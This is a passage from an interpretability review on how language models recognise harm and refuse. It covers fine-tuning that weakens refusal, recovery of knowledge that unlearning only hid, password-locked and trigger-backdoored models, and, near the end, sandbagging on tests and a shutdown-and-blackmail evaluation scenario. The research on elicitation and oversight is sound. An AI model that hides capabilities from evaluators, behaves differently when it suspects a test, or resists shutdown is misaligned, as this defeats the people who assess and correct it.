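Refusal can also fail at the last moment. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the reasoning of several models. In models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer and then fell sharply. Models with better safety training, including the reasoning version of Qwen 3, showed little or no drop.

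During the reasoning, the probe may be detecting harmfulness instead of refusal, because every refusal in its training data responded to a harmful request and the other examples were ordinary chats. This would reconcile its high predictions with the results of Weng and colleagues, who found little refusal before the answer but could detect harmfulness throughout. If so, the weakly trained models recognize that the request is harmful but fail to turn this into a refusal.

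Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. When they switched some of them off, the share of harmful answers fell below 10%. So attention can suppress refusal as well as supply the information about harm that refusal depends on.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar conflict in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In its last layer, the feed-forward part pushes towards refusal and attention pushes against it. Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little damage to its predictions on ordinary text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the second model they tested, late feed-forward parts also pushed towards refusal and attention pushed against it.

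Sarvam often answers harmful requests in Indian languages that it refuses in English. It still encodes harm along nearly the same direction in all six languages tested, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between English and the others at layer 11. The model therefore seems to recognize harm in each language but refuse less reliably in some.

When Kompella and Mahajan added Sarvam's harm direction at a single token, the effect on the refusal score faded within a few layers. When they added it at every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests. They conclude that harm recognition leads to refusal gradually, as the model writes. The single-token result is weak evidence for this, because a refusal word was extremely unlikely at that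 point with or without steering. But the stronger effect of repeated steering suggests that a request can lead to refusal through the model's own reasoning.

### Moral distinctions and refusal

A model's refusals could depend not only on harmfulness but also on broader moral distinctions, such as whether an action is honest or greedy. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether they do in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's public checkpoints.

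The study computed a direction from each of three datasets that contrast moral and neutral texts. For example, one text describes a customer who returns extra change, and another describes a customer who only counts it. The directions formed early, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.87 with their end-of-pretraining versions after 1,000 steps. Instruction tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a cosine similarity of 0.76, and later training barely changed them.

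The refusal direction has a much weaker precursor in the base model than the moral directions do. Its cosine similarity with the corresponding base-model direction was 0.155, compared with 0.76 for the moral directions. Comparable random directions rarely exceed 0.07. Reblitz-Richardson instead compares 0.155 with 0.999 for the moral directions, but that figure is between checkpoints within pretraining. Some of the difference between 0.155 and 0.76 may come from where the study measured each direction. It averaged the moral directions over ordinary text but took the refusal direction from a template token, which a base model has probably seldom seen.

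A causal test then asked what affects refusal. It used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about keeping honest accounts. Patching activations from one request into the other shifts the hidden state along the refusal direction. The study repeated this while restricting the patch to k moral directions and calculated

R(k) = shift from patching k moral directions / shift from patching everything

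It did the same for a direction that tracks the model's moral judgments.

| Moral directions patched | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the shift in refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Share of the shift in moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Adding moral directions accounts for more of the shift in judgment, but the share of the shift in refusal stops rising at three directions. Patching a single harm direction accounts for 0.33 of the shift in refusal, at least as much as all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow signal about harm, not on most of what the model encodes about morality.

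The results fit this conclusion but don't establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero, and by the study's estimate, settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The harm direction also leaves about two-thirds of the shift in refusal unexplained, so refusal may depend mostly on something the study didn't identify. The test measured shifts in hidden states, and the model it used refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a separate test.

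Removing directions from OLMo gives mixed evidence on whether moral judgment and refusal are separate. Removing the refusal direction from the model's weights stopped refusals but barely changed the accuracy of moral judgment (73%, compared with 75% before), which suggests that they are separate. But removing the judgment direction at one layer raised refusals of harmful requests from 62% to 74%, while removing random directions had no effect. Removing the refusal direction at that layer also raised refusals, to 78%, so the single-layer test is hard to interpret.

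Other model families don't all follow OLMo's pattern:

- Llama 3.1 8B seems to draw on moral distinctions broadly. Patching the moral directions produced 0.85 of the full shift in refusal, compared with 0.59 for the harm direction alone. Removing the refusal direction also lowered the accuracy of its moral judgments from 75% to 60%.
- In Qwen 2.5 7B, the moral directions accounted for 0.54 of the shift in refusal and the harm direction for 0.38. With only 19 pairs, the study couldn't tell whether refusal draws on less moral content than judgment does.
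- GPT-OSS-20B resembles OLMo, but only by correlation. During reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the moral content unrelated to harm.

So post-training does not always produce a narrow link to harm. Because these models differ in size, data and training method, the study can't establish what causes the difference.

### Can refusal stand for other behavior?

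Weng's comparison is the broadest evidence here that post-training connects existing recognition to behavior, since refusal writing grew in every pair of models and recognition did not. The researchers trained a new probe for each model, though, so their results support the claim that base models encode the information but don't show that tuned models encode it along the same directions or use it to refuse. A more direct test would be to copy a base model's attention updates into its tuned version and check whether the tuned model then refuses.

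Maruyama and Pace found that harm directions from late in OLMo's pretraining steered the tuned model only modestly, while directions from any stage of post-training worked much better. The cosine similarity between OLMo's base and tuned refusal directions is also low. Together, these results suggest that tuning changes the harm and refusal signals as well as connecting them.

The connection between recognizing harm and refusing may not be fixed. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models still encode harmfulness when they have access to tools, but apply a different threshold for refusing. Much of this change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone asks the model to use it.

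Refusal is also an unusually simple behavior. A model needs roughly one yes-or-no fact about a request to decide whether to refuse, and it can express the refusal in a few stock phrases. Choosing among 15 equally likely tools takes almost four yes-or-no facts (log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9), and writing five physics questions with correctly formatted keywords takes many more. Strengthening the link between one direction and a short list of words could produce most refusals, but not the physics questions.

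This makes refusal one of the cases where the control-only claim is most likely to hold, so confirming the claim here would be weak evidence that it holds for more complex tasks. Signs that tuning changes the refusal direction itself are more informative, because they count against the claim in a case where it should have held easily.

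## What ordinary fine-tuning does to recognition and to refusal

Post-training makes refusal much more common, but further training can weaken it. Companies often fine-tune a released chat model, training it further on examples from their own work. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early report that even common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's refusals, though less than harmful data do.

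If a model refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, it may no longer tell them from harmless ones, or it may still do so but act on the difference less. The refusal rate alone can't show which happened, because a drop from 95% to 50%, for example, could have either cause.

### Freezing the original model's probe

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used five datasets, with 1,600 examples per run. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions with answers, GSM8K contains school math problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. Most runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, while 18 runs changed all the weights.

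An AI judge then measured each version's harmful compliance, the share of 288 harmful requests it helped with. This share rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions, which the researchers count as weakened refusal. One request asks for instructions on how to rob a bank. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B refused it before and after training on GSM8K, but complied after training on Alpaca.

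The researchers trained linear probes on each original model's hidden states to separate harmful from harmless requests. They used the states at the request's last token, which track harmfulness, and those at the template's last token, which track refusal. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to the fine-tuned versions, which also tests whether the layout of the hidden states has stayed the same.

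They measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two groups of requests are:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation within the groups

retention = d′ in the fine-tuned version / d′ in the original model

A retention of 1 means the probe separates the groups as well as before, and 0 means the groups' average scores are the same. The table shows the median retention.

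| | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal weakened (84 versions) | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Refusal held (54 versions) | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. The hidden states at that token changed, often by about half the original distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but harmful and harmless requests stayed about as far apart along the probe's direction as before.

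At the template's last token, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side while harmless ones stayed where they were. In versions with weakened refusal, the gap between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests shrank to 0.53 times its original size, and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.53 / 1.30 ≈ 0.41, close to the measured retention. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average score for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the bank robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca but was still 1.01 after training on GSM8K.

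### How closely the change follows refusal

Retention at the template's last token was lower in versions where compliance with harmful requests rose more. The rank correlation across all versions was −0.87 there, but only 0.16 at the request's last token. In each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusal had lower retention at the template's last token than every version whose refusal did not weaken.

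The type of training data doesn't explain this pattern. Fine-tuning on GSM8K left refusal intact in most models, but in OLMo 2 13B harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points and retention fell to between 0.20 and 0.23.

The pattern also holds for individual requests. At the template's last token, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned version answered had a median position of 0.39 on the same scale, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the request's last token, the answered requests were still at 0.95. The original model's scores poorly predicted which requests would be answered, so the answered requests weren't mainly borderline cases.

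The position doesn't determine whether a model refuses, though. Llama still declined another harmful request whose position fell from 0.97 to 0.30. Retention levels also aren't comparable between models. Some Gemma 3 12B versions retained only 0.42–0.50 although their harmful compliance had risen by at most 8 points, while Qwen3 32B versions with weakened refusal retained 0.57–0.76.

### What the probes may be detecting

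Fine-tuning changes how answers begin, so it could disturb any information at the template's last token. Cao and colleagues tested this with a frozen probe for whether a request is long or short. The length probe's retention at that token was 0.72 in versions where refusal held and 0.58 in versions where it weakened, so part of the harmfulness probe's drop to 0.38 is probably a general disturbance. But the harmfulness probe cleanly separated the two groups in all eight models, while the length probe did so in only two.

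In the fine-tuned versions where refusal had weakened, newly trained linear probes reached 0.67 of the original separation at this token. Nearly half of the loss therefore comes from a change in layout, and a new linear probe can't recover the rest. A frozen nonlinear probe retained 0.51 of the original separation.

The near-perfect results at the request's last token need more cautious interpretation. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that word frequencies alone separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUC of 0.992. Fine-tuning doesn't change the words in a request, so a probe that relies on vocabulary could easily keep working afterward. Cao and colleagues got the same result with harmful and harmless requests of equal length, but matching length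 doesn't rule out differences in vocabulary.

Requests from other sources are a better test. On these, even the original models' probes separated harmful requests from ordinary harmless ones with an AUC of only 0.83–0.96, and from harmless requests written to look harmful with an AUC of 0.67–0.93. Where refusal had weakened, retention was 0.84 at the request's last token and 0.46 at the template's last token. Fine-tuning therefore weakens recognition somewhat on unfamiliar requests, but it weakens the readout just before the answer much more.

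The result is less clear on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe requests are similarly worded. Where refusal had weakened, median retention was 0.96 at the request's last token but 0.80 at the template's last token, a much smaller drop than in the main test. In the LoRA versions of the four Qwen models, it was 0.94 or higher. The researchers measured compliance on other requests, so these versions may still have refused most of XSTest's unsafe ones.

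None of these experiments tests whether the change in hidden states causes refusal to weaken. In a subset of 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal, retention at the template's last token had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order fits the idea that the change in hidden states weakened refusal, but the same weight changes could have caused both.

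### Where the link breaks

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the late computation that turns recognition into refusal. Training all the weights of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 6% to 75%. Training it first on about 10,000 safety examples brought the rate to zero, but the same 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 60%.

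To see what had changed in this safety-trained version, they applied the output weights to its hidden states just before the answer. At each layer, they subtracted the highest score of any compliance word from the highest score of any refusal word. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended above it. This fits the conclusion of *DataShield* (2026) that harmless fine-tuning makes models more compliant overall.

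Guo and colleagues then copied the last layer's hidden state from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the difference in the refusal margin, and they conclude that the last layer's computation is the main cause of the failure. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the last layer's state almost completely determines the word scores, so copying it would restore the margin wherever the damage was. Cao and colleagues found that versions with weakened refusal began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, which suggests that the change starts well before the last layer.

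Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each harmful request, they computed the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal, and used the largest eigenvalue of the average of gg^T as the measure. In the last layer's feed-forward output weights, this value rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for correct answers to science questions. They see this as a sign that refusal depends on a fragile path.

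The increase could instead result from the lost refusals. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's score is 1 − p. If the probability of a refusal word falls from 0.99 to 0.10, this gradient grows from 0.01 to 0.90. A model that has stopped refusing would therefore tend to show higher sensitivity, whatever made it stop.

Their recovery experiment is more informative. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. So few examples probably restore the model's use of something it still has. However, a model that refused everything would also give no harmful answers, and the general benchmarks they used don't test for unnecessary refusals. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" also reduced harmful answers, but this is weak evidence about recognition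 because that opening makes refusal more likely whatever the request.

Llama also did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its score fell from 69% to 55% after training on 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA and 100 examples, the score was still 68%, and the rate of harmful answers was only 2%. Some of the lost refusals may be part of a broader decline caused by changing all the weights.

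### Ranking and threshold after harmful fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues trained six tuned models to comply with harmful requests, using up to 100 harmful examples, after which the models refused almost nothing. To test recognition, they took harmful and harmless requests from a single dataset, where word frequencies alone separated the two with an AUC of only 0.83–0.85. This makes their test harder than the main one by Cao and colleagues.

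Frozen probes from the original models were applied to the hidden states at the template's last token. Across six models, four depths and three runs with 100 harmful examples, the AUC was 0.75–0.995. It was higher than the word-frequency result in 67 of 72 cases. The original decision threshold worked much less well, with an accuracy of 60% or less in 49 cases, where chance is 50%.

These results are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless requests score −2 and harmful ones score 2, with a threshold of 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the scores become −5 and −1. The probe still ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, but it now labels both kinds harmless. Consistent with this, accuracy was lowest where the average score had moved furthest. In Llama 3.1 8B, resetting the threshold using only harmless requests raised average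 accuracy on new requests from 60% to 71%.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal was largely unchanged after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models and their tuned versions, using identical input tokens. The AUC was 0.907–0.944 in the base models and 0.946–0.976 in the tuned ones. They conclude that the separation that survives comes from pretraining. This is mostly right, but the tuned model scored higher in all 12 comparisons, so post-training also improved recognition slightly. Training a new probe for each model doesn't test whether base and tuned models lay out the information in the same way, but Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes trained on base models largely kept working on later versions of the same models.

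### When recognition does suffer

Fine-tuning sometimes weakens recognition. *Q-realign* (2026) reports that it markedly reduced the separation between harmless and malicious inputs. This result could differ from Cao and colleagues' partly because of the choice of token, since measuring only at the template's last token would also show a loss in the models they studied.

Models that specialize in detecting harm may be more vulnerable to fine-tuning. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning degraded all three guard models it tested, and that the damage was worse where safety information was concentrated in fewer directions. LlamaGuard-3 was only partially damaged, with a measure of separation falling from 0.62 to 0.47.

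A frozen probe can also fail because the model still has the information but represents it differently. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), frozen probes on Qwen2.5 3B lost roughly 8–10 points of AUC on XSTest after further training on refusals. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that retraining probes recovered most of the performance lost by frozen ones.

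Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, argue that models which take spoken requests still recognize harm after fine-tuning on harmless data, while text models lose both recognition and refusal. They did not test the claim about text models, and results from Cao and colleagues contradict it. Their evidence about audio models is indirect. The part that processes sound stays fixed during fine-tuning, so the language model receives the same input, but this doesn't show that it still recognizes the input as harmful.

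### What the reverse case adds

Comparing a chat model with its fine-tuned versions avoids much of the difficulty of comparing base and tuned models, because all the versions share a template and normally answer requests. If refusal weakens while the readout at the request's last token stays intact, a lack of assistant behavior is unlikely to be the cause. This pattern is therefore good evidence that the link between recognition and refusal can weaken on its own.

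Post-training may have done more than create that link. In the earlier invented example, post-training doubled the encoding of the request, making the hidden state (2, −1), and changed the output weights to (2, 1), so the model wrote a translation. Suppose further fine-tuning reduces the first weight from 2 to 0.4. The score falls to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the model writes a summary again. A frozen probe from the tuned model would show full retention, even though post-training had strengthened both the encoding and its control over the output.

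## What the evidence means for measuring hidden capabilities

Developers and government institutes that test a model before release usually want to know what it could do for someone determined to get the most out of it. A low test score doesn't prove that the model lacks a capability, because the model may have it and fail to show it. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can do. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, good elicitation can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power.

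Evaluators mostly can't read a base model's capabilities from its hidden states. Even if those states show that the model has recognized a request it doesn't act on, recognizing a request is only part of being able to carry it out.

### Recognizing a request and acting on it

A readout and an output score can agree or disagree, which gives four cases.

| | The model does what was asked | The model doesn't do it |
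|---|---|---|
| A readout finds the request | It has the capability, and the score is a minimum | It may have the capability, so elicitation is worth the effort |
| A readout doesn't find it | It has the capability or used a shortcut, and the readout may have missed something | Nothing shows the capability, but both tests may have missed it |

In the tool-choice tests, the tuned Gemma 3 4B usually wrote the right tool name and the readout usually identified it, so the model belongs in the top left cell. A better prompt might still raise the model's score.

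Its base version, which wrote the name on 3% of requests while the readout found the tool on 75%, belongs in the top right. So does a case from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary experiments. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 multiple-choice questions in a set correctly, but only 48.1% once the prompt stated a harmful purpose. Steering a single internal feature raised this to 93%. This is much stronger evidence of a hidden capability than the Gemma base model provides, because Haiku had already given the right answers under another prompt. An evaluator who used only the prompt with the harmful purpose would have concluded that Haiku knew about half the answers.

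In the bottom left cell, the output is better evidence than the readout. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B is an example, since its output named the right tool far more often than the readout did. But a model can also produce the right output by a shortcut. Pythia 12B may have refused every harmful request only because it was refusing everything. Evaluators can catch this by adding requests where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as harmless ones.

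Zhou's meaningless codes are the clearest example for the bottom-right cell. No base model could have known which format each code stood for, but a short training run taught the pairings. A model's place in this cell therefore reflects only its current state, and a little training can move it out of the cell.

### Counting a readout as a capability

To translate a letter into Finnish, a model has to recognize that the user wants a Finnish translation, know Finnish, and write the result. A readout of the request tests only the first. A model that has read very little Finnish could still encode "translate into Finnish".

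The tool-choice figures show that the gap between readout and output can be a badly misleading measure of hidden capability. The gap is 72 points in Gemma 3 4B base. By the same measure, the small text encoder would have 81 points of hidden capability, although it can't write anything at all.

A readout can still reveal differences that don't show in the output. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Qwen 1.5 models that refused harmful requests almost equally often. Both models in each pair received the same safety training, but one first learned to comply with 1,000 harmful requests. The researchers read both models with a Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a hidden state into the words it makes the model more likely to write. At four points in each answer, they counted how many of the top 20 words named a harmful goal or a means of reaching it.

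The models with the harmful history had more of these words at all three sizes tested. The largest average difference, in the 4B model, was 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine lists. When the researchers trained both groups on harmful examples again, the group with the harmful history started complying sooner.

So the readout picked up something about a model's past that its refusals didn't show. The researchers call it "hidden danger", which goes too far if it means a dangerous capability. When a model was refusing a request about phishing, one of the words the lens found was "phishing". Any model that understood the request might encode that word, even if it couldn't write a convincing phishing message.

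### An order of tests

Evaluators have to get the model to do the task, and it makes sense to start with the help that takes the least effort to provide. At each step, the main risk is that the help itself supplies the capability, so evaluators need a separate check for each one.

| Help given | Check | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| The answer format | The same setup gets known scores from a model that can do the task | The model can do the task when told how to answer |
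| Examples in the prompt | New questions for the final score, and a run with mismatched examples | Anyone who can write a few examples can get the capability |
| Steering | Random directions of the same length | The later layers can produce the behavior |
| Light fine-tuning | Test questions whose answers the training data can't teach | The capability is within cheap reach |
| The same fine-tuning on a control model | The control really lacks the capability | The first model had an advantage before the fine-tuning |

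The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the most recent official guidance on the first two steps. The network, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises that results from a prompt that works badly on a model reveal little about what the model could do with a suitable one. It also warns that a wrongly configured chat template can degrade a model's performance in ways that are hard to see in the average score. Evaluators should therefore compare early results with published ones, and read the transcripts of failed runs for formatting errors, misread instructions and refusals.

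An even easier way to help base models with format is to compare the probabilities they give to the possible answers and ignore what they write. For Gemma 3 4B base, this method gives 49%, which is a much more believable estimate of its ability to choose a tool than its written score of 3% or the readout's 75%.

Searching for a good prompt can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on these questions and reports the best score, that score will average about 27% through luck alone. The International Network calls failing to keep separate data for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompt and settings,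 and 20–30% for the final score. The evaluator shouldn't look at this last set until the tuning is finished. The AI Security Institute also has its researchers record negative results, which helps others judge how hard they tried before reporting that a model couldn't do something.

Even good examples may teach a model only style, as Zhao and colleagues' tests with answers alone suggested. An improved score therefore doesn't mean the model learned the task from the examples, or that it needed to.

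### How well does elicitation find what is there?

To find out how often these methods miss a capability, researchers need models with known capabilities. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) creates such models by training them to show a capability only when the prompt contains a password. Some of them also received circuit-breaking, a kind of training that makes the capability harder to bring out without the password.

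On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both kinds of model, and steering did not. Prompting didn't always work on the circuit-broken models, and only fine-tuning recovered their hidden capability on code generation. *The Elicitation Game* recommends that evaluators fine-tune a model if they can. If they lack good demonstrations of the task, it recommends training the model not to refuse. If they can't train the model at all, it recommends combining examples in the prompt with a pre-written start to the answer.

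A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that a capability is missing, because a better vector might have worked, as the earlier results with trained vectors showed. Success is more informative if the same direction works across many different questions.

These password-locked models are artificial, however, and fine-tuning may work less well on capabilities that a model hides or lacks for other reasons. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists some ordinary ways it can fail. A model's best strategy for a task may be one no person would use, so training it to imitate human solutions could make it perform worse. It may also need more examples than the evaluator has. Failure after serious fine-tuning is much stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability than failure under one prompt, but training methods no one tried might still work.

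### Ruling out that the training taught the task

A model that succeeds at a task after fine-tuning may have just learned it from the fine-tuning. One way to check is to test the model on things the fine-tuning data can't teach. Deeb and Roger did this in 2024 with models that developers had trained to forget certain facts. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), they fine-tuned the models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that couldn't be worked out from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. The fine-tuning can't have taught the models those facts, so they must still have had them.

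This remedy works for separate facts, but not for a skill such as writing code, where every example teaches something about the next problem. For skills, evaluators need a control model that should lack the capability, and they should give it exactly the same training. The useful number is then

advantage = score of the tested model after training − score of the control after training

Suppose light training raises a model from 5% to 70% on some task. If the same training raises the control from 5% to 65%, the training probably taught most of the skill. If the control only reaches 10%, the tested model already had most of what it needed. The first result is hardly reassuring to someone judging risk, though, because anyone with the training examples can give the skill to a model that never had it.

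The cleanest control is a copy of the model pretrained without any text on the subject, but making one is expensive. Anthropic has tested a cheaper method called GRAM, which puts what a model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module during training. Deleting the module removed the capability about as well as never training on that subject, and a small amount of later training on the subject restored it no more easily than in a model that had never been trained on it. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, so it isn't yet clear whether GRAM would work for the models that institutes most want to test.

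Training a model to forget the subject would take much less compute still. But the model would be a bad control if the training only suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Anthropic found this problem with the unlearning technique it compared with GRAM, where a little fine-tuning restored the knowledge.

### What unlearning leaves in place

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside unlearned models to see what had happened to the knowledge. They studied individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. Each neuron i has an activation aᵢ, which depends on the text, and a fixed output vector wᵢ. It changes the hidden state by

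h ← h + aᵢwᵢ

A neuron therefore works like a steering vector that the model itself switches on and off. Researchers had mostly given up on single neurons because the same neuron often responds to unrelated texts. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to a question about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). In about 99% or more of the cases they sampled, a neuron did not add two unrelated concepts at once.

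The unlearning study used public models that had been trained by various methods to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and tested them on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about hacking. 凤凰网 reports the main numbers. In the usual test, where the model picks a letter from A to D, some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer, using only questions it had answered correctly before unlearning. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the right answer still ranked first on most of these questions.

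This result should be checked against a control model that knows nothing about hacking. Such a model might also rank the correct answer first more than a quarter of the time, because test writers sometimes make the correct answer sound more plausible than the others.

Interventions on the hidden states give better evidence. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the hidden states in a common direction. For two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing just this direction raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing one direction can hardly add facts about hacking, so the facts must still have been in the network.

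In some of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning also brought back some of the right answers. This is slightly weaker evidence, because the restored state comes from the original model and might carry part of the answer. But a few dozen is very few. 凤凰网 reports that in the companion study, making the model lose a single fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

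The methods hid the knowledge in different ways. With gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less probable, and three related methods, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network and then be outweighed near the end. These four methods had greatly strengthened neurons that were active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50. Other methods worked more like a hidden trigger, where text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that scrambles the later computation. The models that looked most successful on the standard letter test were of this second kind, so they may have kept the knowledge.

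Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. That is a fair summary for the 14 models. For the other nine, the probability test doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because this test too can miss knowledge that is present.

A Microsoft Research article, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from models' behavior. Standard tests suggested that models had forgotten certain information, but different questions and prompts recovered it. In the best case, this worked in 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

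### Old neurons in fine-tuned models

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Galichin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders. If neurons keep their functions, evaluators can use descriptions of what each one adds to the output to help explain what a model was trained to do, without new labels or probes.

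The test used 68 adapters, which are the additions that LoRA trains. According to 凤凰网, 58 had given a model a hidden behavior and ten were clean. One model, for example, gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another would start talking about Israeli food only in 2027, a year that none of the audit prompts mentioned. An auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, had to work out what each model had learned without any description of its training. It examined each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools.

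| Tools | Hidden behavior identified |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the largest changes from fine-tuning | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readouts | 75% |

Most of the gain over reading outputs comes from the steering, which doesn't need neurons. The figures also leave out the ten clean models, so they don't show how often the auditor suspected a clean model. A LoRA adapter makes only a limited change to a model's weights, which leaves little room for new neuron functions, so full post-training might rely less on existing ones.

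The audit shows that neuron readouts can help measure capabilities by suggesting what the evaluator should try to elicit. With output tests alone, the evaluator would have had to guess the date correctly to find the 2027 trigger.

### Reading a model's suspicion that it is being tested

All of these tests depend on the model performing as well as it can. Several studies have found that models can deliberately underperform on a capability test when something in the prompt or their training gives them a reason to. Evaluators therefore want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, even if it doesn't say so.

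Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a readout that can help, and Anthropic used it in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h and writes a description z of it in ordinary English. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance |h − ĥ|² small. The researchers report the result as

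fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description is no more useful than guessing the average. The trained pairs reached 0.6–0.8.

In one safety test, Claude plays an assistant that learns an engineer plans to shut it down, and also learns something it could use to blackmail him. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a run in which Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. The model's written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer's description of its hidden states included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

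Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measurement changes when it should. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Measured awareness was more common in evaluations than in real use. It fell when they made the test scenarios more realistic and changed as expected when they steered the model's awareness of being evaluated. These results held even in transcripts where the model said almost nothing about being tested.

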